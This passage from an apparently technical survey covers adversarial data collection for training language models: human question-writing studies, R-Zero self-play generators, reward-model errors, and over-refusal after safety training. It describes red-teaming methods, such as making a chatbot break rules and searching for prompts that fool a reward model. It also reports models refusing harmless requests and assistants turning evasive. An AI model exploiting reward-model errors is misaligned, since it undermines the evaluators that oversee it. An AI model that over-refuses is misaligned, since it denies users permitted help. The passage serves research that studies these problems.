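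Questions written against one model remained useful for training stronger ones. Bartolo and colleagues took questions that RoBERTa could not answer after ordinary training and retrained it on each adversarial set. Its F1 on those questions rose to 39.9 with the set written against BiDAF and 41.0 with the set written against RoBERTa. Developers may therefore be able to keep using adversarial data when a better model appears. But models did progressively worse on ordinary questions as the model their training questions were written against got stronger.

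### A randomized test on question answering

Neither study had a control arm in which similar workers wrote about the same passages without a model to beat. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) added one, randomly assigning 741 question writers to three arms. Writers in one arm tried to fool BERT, those in another tried to fool ELECTRA, and those in the control arm had no model. Neither model changed during the study, so this was a single round.

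Workers in all three arms used the same 10,000 passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions on each. They had nearly the same instructions and the same base pay of $0.75 per passage. Workers in the adversarial arms earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the live model and the bonus. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

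Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. If two of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT, they took:

- those two questions for a "fooled" set;
- any two of the five for a "random adversarial" set, whether or not they fooled BERT;
- any two of the five that the control arm wrote on the same passage.

This gave three sets of 11,300 training questions, with the same number of questions on each passage. Comparing the two adversarial sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

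The table shows their average results for RoBERTa, as the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The adversarial tests are the three from *Beat the AI*. The ordinary tests are 11 of the 12 datasets from MRQA, a public collection that covers subjects such as news, trivia and biomedicine. The twelfth, DROP, is itself adversarial. The "existing questions" are 23,100 ordinary ones that Kaushik and colleagues had used to train the live models.

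| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled only | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Random adversarial | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 45.7 |
| Existing questions alone | 26.7 | 47.4 |
| Existing + fooled only | 36.9 | 42.1 |
| Existing + random adversarial | 37.0 | 47.1 |
| Existing + written without a model | 28.7 | 48.4 |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores on other adversarial questions by about eight or nine points but lowered scores on ordinary ones. Most of this loss came from keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT. With randomly chosen adversarial questions, the loss was 2.7 points, or 1.3 when the training set also included the existing questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT to the existing ones lowered RoBERTa's scores on the ordinary tests by five points.

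Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool the model affects the results more than succeeding does. If so, a generator that keeps only the prompts the policy fails on might discard the more useful part of the data. Nie and colleagues had found that confirmed model errors were much more valuable than their unverified examples. But their adversarial test sets contain only model errors, which favors training on model errors, and some of their unverified examples may have had wrong labels.

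The pattern was similar but weaker for questions written against ELECTRA. RoBERTa averaged 44.6 on the ordinary tests after training on the fooled set, 46.0 after training on the random adversarial set and 47.3 after training on the control set. Some models gained little even on adversarial tests. BERT, for example, averaged 16.9 on those tests after training on the questions that had fooled it, and 17.7 after training on the control questions.

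The live model also changed what people asked about. Of the 1,130 questions held out from each set, 148 began with "when" in the control set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the fooled set. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to avoid dates because BERT was good at them. Questions that required work with numbers became more common. A training set of one model's failures underrepresents what that model does well, and another model may still need training on those things.

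### Twenty rounds on the same ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of data collection was too few, so they ran 20 rounds for NLI under three conditions: no model, a fixed RoBERTa model, and a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. To make so many rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, chosen from old books. (This paper is separate from the GPT-Red work, whose first author is also named Wallace.)

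Each condition produced 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. Wallace and colleagues ran the conditions in parallel at the same time of day, and nobody could take part in more than one. They don't report assigning workers at random, so differences between the groups could have affected the results.

For the main test, the team and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages without using a model. They removed 21 because too few other people chose the intended label. This design tests whether adversarial training data helps with examples that nobody wrote to fool a model.

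Over the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy then levelled off with ordinary data but kept rising with both kinds of adversarial data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained opponent was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent finished in between, and the differences between all three models were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

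Some of the advantage carried over to a different model, ALBERT. The last row of the table shows tests on other passages.

| Test | Written without a model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, same ten passages | About 79% | In between | 84.4% |
| ALBERT, same ten passages | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| RoBERTa, two datasets with other passages | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

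ALBERT had scored 69.1% before this training, so the ordinary data provided most of its improvement. On the datasets with other passages, none of the three RoBERTa models did noticeably better than the model they had all started from. The 20 rounds helped only on passages the model had trained on, each with about 700 examples.

Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider a small number of adversarial examples better value, because the ordinary data had largely stopped helping. Their argument applies once a developer has plenty of data on a narrow subject, but not in the early rounds, when ordinary examples were both cheaper and more effective.

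### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in at least five ways: the task, the number of rounds, whether the opponent changed, which examples went into training, and the kind of test. Direct evidence supports some of these differences as explanations for the results.

The amount of data mattered, because the ranking of the three conditions reversed as Wallace and colleagues collected more. Retraining the model people wrote against also helped, since it produced better data than a fixed model over the same number of rounds. But retraining can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because even writing against a fixed model eventually produced better data than writing with no model.

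The choice of test may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Kaushik and colleagues found a loss on other datasets, while Wallace and colleagues found a gain on familiar passages but none on other datasets. These results are compatible if adversarial writing teaches a model more about the material the writers worked from but little that transfers to ordinary text from elsewhere. This is an inference from two studies with different tasks, and neither tested it directly.

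As a baseline for other work, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (*Models in the Loop*, 2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. They trained ELECTRA on 2,000 questions from each group and measured F1.

| Test | Written without a model | Written against a model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, ordinary questions | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Questions written against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
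| Questions written against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| MRQA, average | 52.0 | 58.8 |

Adversarial writing helped on MRQA in the 2021 assistant study, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had found that it did harm. Both studies used the same task, a fixed target model and a single round, so these don't explain the difference. The selection of examples may partly explain it. The 2021 study kept every valid question, and fewer than 2% of the adversarial ones had fooled the model. This fits the idea that trying to fool a model is more useful than succeeding, but selection can't be the full explanation, because Kaushik and colleagues' random adversarial questions still did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

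Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, because it is more varied than ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues instead found that ordinary data did better in the early rounds. The studies also used different passages and had people write against different models, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

### Errors, variety and dependence on one model

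A worker paid to fool a model can succeed with an ambiguous or mislabelled example, just as a generator rewarded for the policy's failures can. Checks by other people remove many of these examples. Wallace and colleagues discarded 30% of the statements written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the retrained one. When Nie and colleagues had an expert examine 500 verified examples from each round, only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. However, they did not verify every training example. Validators may also reject some questions only because the questions are difficult.

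People who write against a changing model seem to avoid some of the repetition that affects automatic generators. In samples of equal size, Wallace and colleagues counted 23,300 distinct word pairs in the ordinary data and 25,600 in the data written against the retrained model. Average length rose from 10 words to 12. One ordinary statement from the last round was that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. The statement "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires the reader to count relatives, fooled the retrained model.

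The adversarial statements also contained fewer clues to their labels. A model that saw the statement without the passage guessed the label correctly 75% of the time for ordinary data and 70% for data from the retrained opponent. People tend to write false statements in recognizable ways, for example by adding "not", and a model can learn these patterns instead of how to read the passage. Wallace and colleagues believe that greater variety and fewer of these clues explain the better results, but they did not test either cause separately.

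The types of difficulty changed between rounds in *Adversarial NLI*. Reasoning about numbers appeared in 38% of examples in the first round and under 20% in the third, while wordplay, synonyms and outside knowledge became more common. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labelled the types of reasoning in all three development sets by hand, so developers can see which types a model still gets wrong.

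Writing prompts against one model can also produce data that suits only that model. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues picked a RoBERTa model at random from a group for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single training run. The whole group still scored below chance on the resulting test sets, which shows that the models shared some weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues went further in a fourth round by using two models with different architectures. GPT-Red automates the same precaution by training against several policies.

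### Helping people write faster

As models improve, fooling them takes longer. In the 2021 experiment, the model was so strong that workers needed a median of 81 minutes for each valid question that fooled it. Bartolo and colleagues therefore gave some workers a generative annotation assistant, a language model that suggested questions about the passage for the worker to accept, edit or ignore. Some versions also suggested the answer.

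The team compared 20 arrangements, with random assignment, and collected 2,000 questions from each. They varied the assistant's training data and how it chose suggestions. It could offer its most probable questions, those the opponent was least certain about, or those the opponent answered worst. The table shows some of the results for assistants trained on the questions in *Beat the AI*.

| Arrangement | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the model | Seconds per fooling question | F1, questions written against BERT | F1, MRQA |
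|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.6% | 11,537 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Model to beat, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.9% | 4,863 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Probable questions suggested | 54.2 | 3.1% | 2,458 | 36.9 | 56.8 |
| Probable questions and answers suggested | 38.5 | 5.6% | 988 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Questions the model answers badly, with answers | 44.2 | 9.5% | 668 | 36.2 | 55.2 |

Bartolo and colleagues report that the best assistant for speed cut the time per question by 37%. Another raised the share of questions that fooled the model about fivefold and cut the time for each such question from 81 minutes to 11. They also report gains of up to 6.1 points on the tests written against BERT.

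The assistants did not improve performance more broadly. All 15 arrangements that combined an assistant with a model to beat scored lower on MRQA than unassisted adversarial writing, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. Each result comes from one set of only 2,000 questions, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Still, the fooling rate was a poor guide to the value of the data. The last arrangement in the table fooled the model five times as often as unassisted workers, but its data was worse for ordinary tests. The assistants may have steered workers towards the kinds of question in their own training data.

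It can also help to have workers edit existing text. In a project on detecting positive and negative opinions, Kiela and colleagues report that workers who edited a real review to fool the model produced more varied sentences than workers who started from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues also recommend giving workers existing questions to edit, which might keep the new questions closer to ordinary ones. eva's rewriter similarly starts from existing prompts.

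### Writing against a chatbot

All these studies depend on questions with one correct answer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to apply the method to models that generate text.

DeepMind used written rules to address this problem when training Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). In what the researchers call adversarial probing, a worker received one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, and tried to make the chatbot break it. People then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a model that predicts rule violations, and used its predictions together with ordinary preference scores in reinforcement learning. With such a narrow instruction, the worker knows what counts as success, much as with a known answer in question answering.

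When people tried to make Sparrow break the rules, it did so in 8% of conversations. An earlier version, which relied on a written prompt instead of this training, broke them about three times as often. The comparison tests the whole training method, so it can't show how much adversarial probing contributed.

Anthropic collected preferences in a similar way for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, which was then treated as the rejected one in training. Choosing the more harmful response steered the conversation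 towards the model's weaknesses, but it gave the policy fewer examples of good replies to harmful requests, and the trained policy tended to be evasive.

Bai and colleagues also retrained their models roughly every week and gave workers the new versions. To test the value of fresh data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. One set came entirely from early models, and the other included comparisons from later ones. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixed set. This experiment is closer to preference collection than any of the question-answering studies, but the later models changed the responses as well as the conversations, so better responses to the same prompts might have produced a similar gain.

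## How generated prompts become invalid and repetitive

When people wrote questions to fool a model, a question usually counted as a success only after other people confirmed that it made sense. R-Zero has no such check. It gives its generator the highest reward when half of the policy's answers to a question agree, and a flawed question can divide the answers just as well as a hard one. Over several rounds, R-Zero's questions became less valid and more repetitive, and the policy ended up worse than before training.

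### Why flawed questions earn high rewards

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) prints questions from successive rounds of R-Zero to show how they grew more complex. One from the second round describes a town of n residents who form clubs of four. There are 126 times as many ways to set up the clubs as to set up just one, and the task is to find the smallest n. The question doesn't specify the number of clubs. If 126 is the number of possible clubs, n is 9, because nine people contain 126 groups of four. If the residents form two separate clubs, one after the other, n is 13, because nine people are left for the second club. If half of the policy's answers were 9 and half were 13, the generator would earn the full difficulty reward.

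One fifth-round question has no answer. It defines a number n as "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n) by any divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with it except 1. It asks for the smallest super-divisible number with one further property. But 1 divides every number and leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no super-divisible number exists. *R-Diverse* presents the question as an example of growing sophistication. If three of the policy's ten answers happened to match, R-Zero would keep the question and train the policy towards that answer.

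R-Zero's filter removes some flawed questions, but it also removes questions on which the policy's answers nearly always agree, and most of those are probably valid and easy. The filter can therefore raise the share of flawed questions in the training data.

### How many questions were invalid

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds. (Their team includes R-Zero's first author and is different from the one behind *R-Diverse*.) They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judge whether each question was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.64% were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

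In a larger sample from the policy's training sets, GPT-5.6 Sol found 1,317 invalid questions. Of these, 28.9% contained contradictions, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% were missing information.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge and the training run. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to count a question as valid only if it was self-contained and solvable and had an answer that could be graded without dispute. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* used a weaker judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on its own R-Zero run with the same base model. This judge accepted 850 of the 946 fifth-round questions that passed the filter, or about 90%. That run had also drifted towards easy questions, with average agreement rising from 0.50 to 0.86 between the first two rounds, so the judges may not explain the whole difference. The decline that Li and colleagues measured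 with one judge is better evidence than any single percentage.

To test whether invalid questions harm the policy, Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other by GPT-5.6 Sol, with their difficulty changed as little as possible. The untrained model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the set with invalid questions raised the average only to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91.

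The experiment shows that repairing the questions was worthwhile, but it doesn't show why. The repaired set had 507 more usable questions, which a stronger model had rewritten. Training on only the 766 valid questions would have shown whether the invalid ones did harm or just took the place of useful ones.

### The same question in different words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol group 200 fifth-round questions by their mathematical task. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's method had split the largest type into 22 clusters. A question's penalty equals its cluster's share of the batch, so splitting a type weakens the penalty. If one type filled 40% of a batch, each of its questions would have a penalty of 0.40 in a single cluster, but less than 0.02 if the type were split into 22 equal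 clusters.

*R-Diverse* gives examples of disguised repeats. Three questions ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, each with a slightly different opening. Two others ask how many ways there are to paint a row of houses so that no neighbors match, one with 10 houses and 3 colors, the other with 20 houses and 10 colors. The same formula, k(k−1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n houses and k colors, gives both answers. The second painting question is also ambiguous because it calls for a "unique" color for each house, which is impossible with 20 houses and 10 colors if "unique" means that no two houses match.

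Because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, its generator can also repeat questions from earlier rounds. *R-Diverse* used GPT-4o to compare new questions with their three closest matches from earlier rounds. The share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These levels are probably too high, since GPT-4o was told to treat questions as duplicates if they used the same technique and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise may come from having more old questions to match against.

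Simple measures of variety can miss repetition. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* tracked the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, but question length rose sharply during the recovery. A longer question contains more distinct word pairs even if its content isn't new. The paper argues that length also explains much of the rise in difficulty, because the longer questions were harder to process but didn't require deeper reasoning.

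In the experiments in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, most of the loss of diversity came between the first and second rounds, so a fix introduced after the first round might come too late. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, soon stopped changing. Two common measures, word overlap between questions and the share of questions unlike earlier ones, stayed flat throughout, so a developer who watched only those two would have missed the decline.

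### Rewarding only valid and new questions

Li and colleagues' fix, R-Quest, first trains the policy to recognize invalid questions. It uses 1,943 questions from R-Zero's training sets, labeled with GPT-5.6 Sol's validity verdicts and reference answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or for correctly returning INVALID, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for other mistakes. The penalty discourages the policy from rejecting every question that is hard for it.

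During self-play, each of the generator's questions goes through up to three checks:

1. The policy answers nine times and may return INVALID. If the share of INVALID responses, u, is above one-half, the reward is ½ − u, which is negative.
2. Otherwise, the policy answers ten more times under ordinary instructions. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the difficulty reward is s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller.
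3. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others, picked at random from the same batch. If any of them is the same type of exercise, the reward becomes 0.

The table applies the rule to invented results.

| Question | INVALID responses | Matching answers | Same type among the eight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous clubs question | 6 of 9 | Not needed | Not needed | ½ − 6/9 = −0.17 |
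| Valid, difficult and new | 2 of 9 | 6 of 10 | No | 0.4 |
| Valid and difficult, but repeated | 2 of 9 | 6 of 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Valid and new, but easy | 0 of 9 | 10 of 10 | No | 0 |

Comparing each question in a full batch of 2,048 with only eight others takes about 16,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 2.1 million. Questions of a common type still seldom pass. If a fraction p of the other questions are of the same type, the chance of passing is about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%.

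With this check, the five most common types made up 24% of the policy's training questions in the fifth round, compared with 69% for R-Zero. Doubling the number of comparisons to 16 increased variety further but lowered the mathematics scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also suppressed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the policy could still have learned from.

The validity check makes many mistakes. After ten rounds, the policy rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a set of 297 held out from training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%, so it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. These figures come from single responses, and a majority vote over nine responses may be more accurate. But if the policy tends to reject valid questions because they are hard, the check steers the generator away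 from problems at the edge of the policy's ability. The published results don't show which valid questions it rejected.

From the fourth round onwards, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 94.5% to 97.5% of R-Quest's questions valid. The policy had learned what to reject from GPT-5.6 Sol's own labels, so these high rates partly show that it learned that model's standard. The benchmark scores are a more independent test.

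### What happened over ten rounds

Li and colleagues continued R-Zero and R-Quest for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.10 in the third round and then fell to 34.60, which is 11.57 points below the untrained model. R-Quest finished at 51.92, its highest score and 5.75 points above the untrained model. *R-Diverse* reports a similar decline for R-Zero on the same model, from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five. On the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero fell less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

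Invalid questions can't be the whole explanation, because R-Zero's share of valid questions was higher in the tenth round, at 49%, than in the fifth. By then, the policy's majority answer, which serves as the pseudo-label, was correct on only about 2% of the valid questions, compared with 55% for R-Quest. A policy that learns wrong answers in one round repeats them in the next round's majority vote, so errors can build up even after the questions stop getting worse.

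When Li and colleagues removed the validity check from R-Quest, performance collapsed in the later rounds. Removing the novelty check instead caused a milder decline, and performance stayed above the untrained model's, so the validity check was evidently more important for keeping the gains. The policy's judgement of validity also had to improve along with the generator, since freezing the validity judge lowered the best five-round average from 51.64 to 49.93.

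The ten-round comparison covers one small model, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In a five-round test on OctoThinker-3B, a Llama-family model, the score rose from 24.90 to 30.69 with R-Quest and to 28.25 with R-Zero.

### Four other repairs

**Memory of past questions.** R-Diverse compares each question with all those that passed the filter in earlier rounds. A coding model first turns the question into a short Python program, with generic names in place of apples or houses, and a second model converts the program into an embedding. Two questions with different stories but the same method should then look alike. The penalty depends on the closest match and on the average similarity to the whole memory:

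penalty = ½ × max(0, closest − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average − 0.25)

A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 loses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is half the maximum difficulty reward. Old questions also make up 30% of the policy's training data to keep it from forgetting earlier skills. GPT-4o's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53% under this method, even as the memory grew.

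R-Diverse does not address validity. Its instructions tell the coding model to guess the most likely meaning of a flawed question rather than complain about it, so an ambiguous question still gets a program. The method also depends on tasks that can be written as code, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The size of R-Diverse's benefit is uncertain. In its own paper, it scored 52.59 on the 4-billion-parameter model, 3.5 points above R-Zero's best. When Li and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, it scored 49.82, only 0.7 above R-Zero. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in ways that affected the result.

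**Limits on word choice.** Vocabulary dropout blocks a random selection of tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes with, and changes the selection for every batch. The generator can't settle on one template because some of the template's words will usually be unavailable. If a quarter of the tokens are blocked, a phrase of ten different tokens is fully available in only about 6% of batches.

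The best dropout strength depended on model size. Blocking a quarter of the tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15% raised the smaller policy's average to 39.3. Dropout also reduced the share of the larger generator's stated answers that were correct in the last round, from 38% to 32%. These errors matter because *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* trains the policy on the generator's answers instead of majority votes. Even so, dropout increased the number of questions with correct answers and suitable difficulty from 163 to 325, because many more questions fell within the target difficulty range. The method doesn't detect invalid questions, and the paper recommends combining it with stronger verification.

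R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, gives the generator zero to five human-labelled examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions from the web. With these examples, the variety and length of the generated questions stayed stable during training. The policy also trains on the human examples, so better questions may explain only part of its improvement in scores.

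**Source documents.** *SPICE* (2025) gives the generator a document that the policy doesn't see and takes the reference answer from it. The generator then has less need to invent facts, and it can ask about things the policy doesn't already know, which is difficult when both start as copies of one model. The generator is rewarded only for valid questions, and the reward is highest when half of the policy's answers are correct. A question may still be badly worded even if the document can settle its answer.

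The R-Few paper compares these methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. It takes the SPICE scores from SPICE's own report, so differences in testing may have affected the comparison.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
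| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |

### The outside help that remains

R-Zero's appeal was that it needed no data beyond a base model. Most of the repairs give up some of that independence.

| Repair | What it adds | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| R-Quest | Judgements of validity and novelty | GPT-5.6 Sol labels the starting data; the labelled questions make up 10% of later training |
| R-Diverse | Memory of past questions | A 7-billion-parameter coding model and a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder, throughout training |
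| Vocabulary dropout | Random limits on word choice | None |
| R-Few | Human examples | About 2,300 or 11,600 labelled questions |
| SPICE | Facts and answers from documents | A large collection of documents |

R-Quest does not need a stronger model once self-play begins, but its starting data contains only mathematics questions. To use the method for advice or creative writing, a developer would need new labelled examples and a different definition of an invalid request. R-Quest treats any question without a single gradable answer as invalid, and most requests for advice or writing have many acceptable answers.

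## What is lost when training prompts differ from users' prompts

A prompt can pass every check for validity and novelty and still be unlike anything a user would send. Training on many such prompts can make the policy worse at responding to users' prompts.

### Two distributions

Let g(x) be the share of training prompts that are prompt x, and u(x) its share of the prompts that users send. If f(x) is the policy's failure rate on x, training lowers the first of these averages, while users experience the second:

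- training failures = sum of g(x) × f(x) over all prompts
- failures in use = sum of u(x) × f(x) over all prompts

Lowering the failure rate on training prompts doesn't guarantee a lower failure rate on users' prompts. A policy uses the same parameters for hard and ordinary prompts, so an update for one kind can change its responses to the other. It could in principle improve on hard prompts without getting worse on ordinary ones, but the invented figures below show how the overall failure rate can rise.

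| Prompts | Share of use | Failures before targeted training | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 4% | 6% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 5.8% | 6.45% |

If half of the training prompts were hard, the developer would see the failure rate on the training distribution fall from 22% to 10.5%, while users would see slightly more failures.

The trade can still be worth making. If all failures count equally, the policy breaks even when hard prompts make up 7.4% of use. If they make up only 5%, it breaks even when a failure on a hard prompt is about 1.5 times as harmful as one on an ordinary prompt. A medical assistant whose hard prompts concern drug interactions could easily meet that condition, while a tool for drafting emails might not. The share of hard prompts can also change, since attackers send whatever prompts work. And if users avoid requests that a model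 handles badly, past use understates demand for them.

A targeted generator is meant to raise the share of hard prompts, but it may also change the prompts' subject, length and style. For example, eva's prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding. Such changes have drawbacks and do not necessarily help the policy with its weaknesses.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model learns from a particular collection of prompts and responses, and its scores are less reliable on other material. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which accuracy was 72.3% on familiar material, 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The small drop from translation is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how accuracy would change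 on harder prompts, because translating a prompt doesn't make its subject harder.

Some rewrites add the kind of requirement that reward models grade worst. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the correct response from four. The best model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on prompts with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues made these prompts by adding constraints to users' requests, much as eva's rewriter adds requirements to a seed prompt.

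They also measured what happens when a reward model and a policy train on different prompts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, always using prompts from the Tulu 3 preference mixture. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table covers reward models from the same model family as the policy, except for three that scored badly, including some that the team had deliberately trained on reversed labels.

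| Reward model's training data | Number of reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the policy's prompt collection | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Came only from another collection | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

The two mismatched reward models produced weaker policies even though they scored higher on RewardBench 2 than seven of the other nine. The collections also differ in their responses and labels, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

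*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with complex prompts during the training of a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon. In the last stage, a public reward model scored the policy's responses. When the prompts came from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with broad, complex instructions, the reward rose slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model couldn't score these prompts reliably and switched to another dataset. They give no figures for the failed run.

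### When a generator finds the evaluator's mistakes

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal definition of a reward-model error. For a prompt x, the reward model R ranks response A above response B although the true reward R* ranks them the other way:

R(x, A) > R(x, B) while R*(x, A) < R*(x, B)

If eva selected such a prompt, the resulting preference pair would train the policy towards the worse response.

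Searches for adversarial prompts have found similar errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives an example from Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that make a target model respond unsafely. The first version rated each prompt by the probability that a reward model would classify the response as unsafe. The search found prompts that worked on the target, but its archive filled with ineffective prompts that fooled the reward model. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a related failure in a trained generator, whose reward kept rising while its prompts lost the intent of the original requests.

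Selecting prompts by reward gap could have a milder version of this effect, because a modest preference for noisy prompts can build up over several rounds. Suppose that 10% of prompts are unfamiliar to the reward model, and that its errors make their gaps twice as large as those of other prompts. Drawing seeds in proportion to the gap raises the unfamiliar share to 18%. If rewrites of unfamiliar prompts are just as unfamiliar, the share reaches 31% after a second round and 47% after a third.

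### Retraining the reward model

One remedy is to collect new preference labels as training proceeds and update the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025) studied this in AlpacaFarm, a controlled test environment. The policy generally exploited the reward model's quirks less in later rounds, as the reward model moved closer to the true preferences, but each further round brought a smaller improvement.

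New labels are expensive, so other methods try to get more from the existing ones:

- **Adapting to new responses.** *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses after each pass of training, without labels for those responses. The policy improved faster as a result.
- **Reweighting old comparisons.** *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes.
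- **Training on corrupted text.** Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, penalize a reward model when changes such as swapped words or inserted sentences raise a response's score. They report that policies trained with the improved reward models exploited them less.

These methods all deal with changes in the responses. A generator also changes the prompts, and the old labels may not show how to judge responses to the new ones. For example, reweighting comparisons of recipes won't teach a reward model to compare legal arguments.

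### Over-refusal after adversarial training

The clearest evidence that training can make a model worse on ordinary prompts comes from safety training. The assistant that Bai and colleagues trained in 2022 tended to be evasive, and recent experiments measure a similar problem called over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this cost with a control arm. They selected existing adversarial prompts instead of generating new ones:

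1. The policy answered each of 5,000 adversarial prompts 64 times, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful.
2. A program kept the prompts that drew harmful responses sometimes but not always. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this left 2,388.
3. The program paired each prompt with one of the policy's own safe responses.
4. The policy learned to imitate those responses, using either the half of the prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses or a random half.

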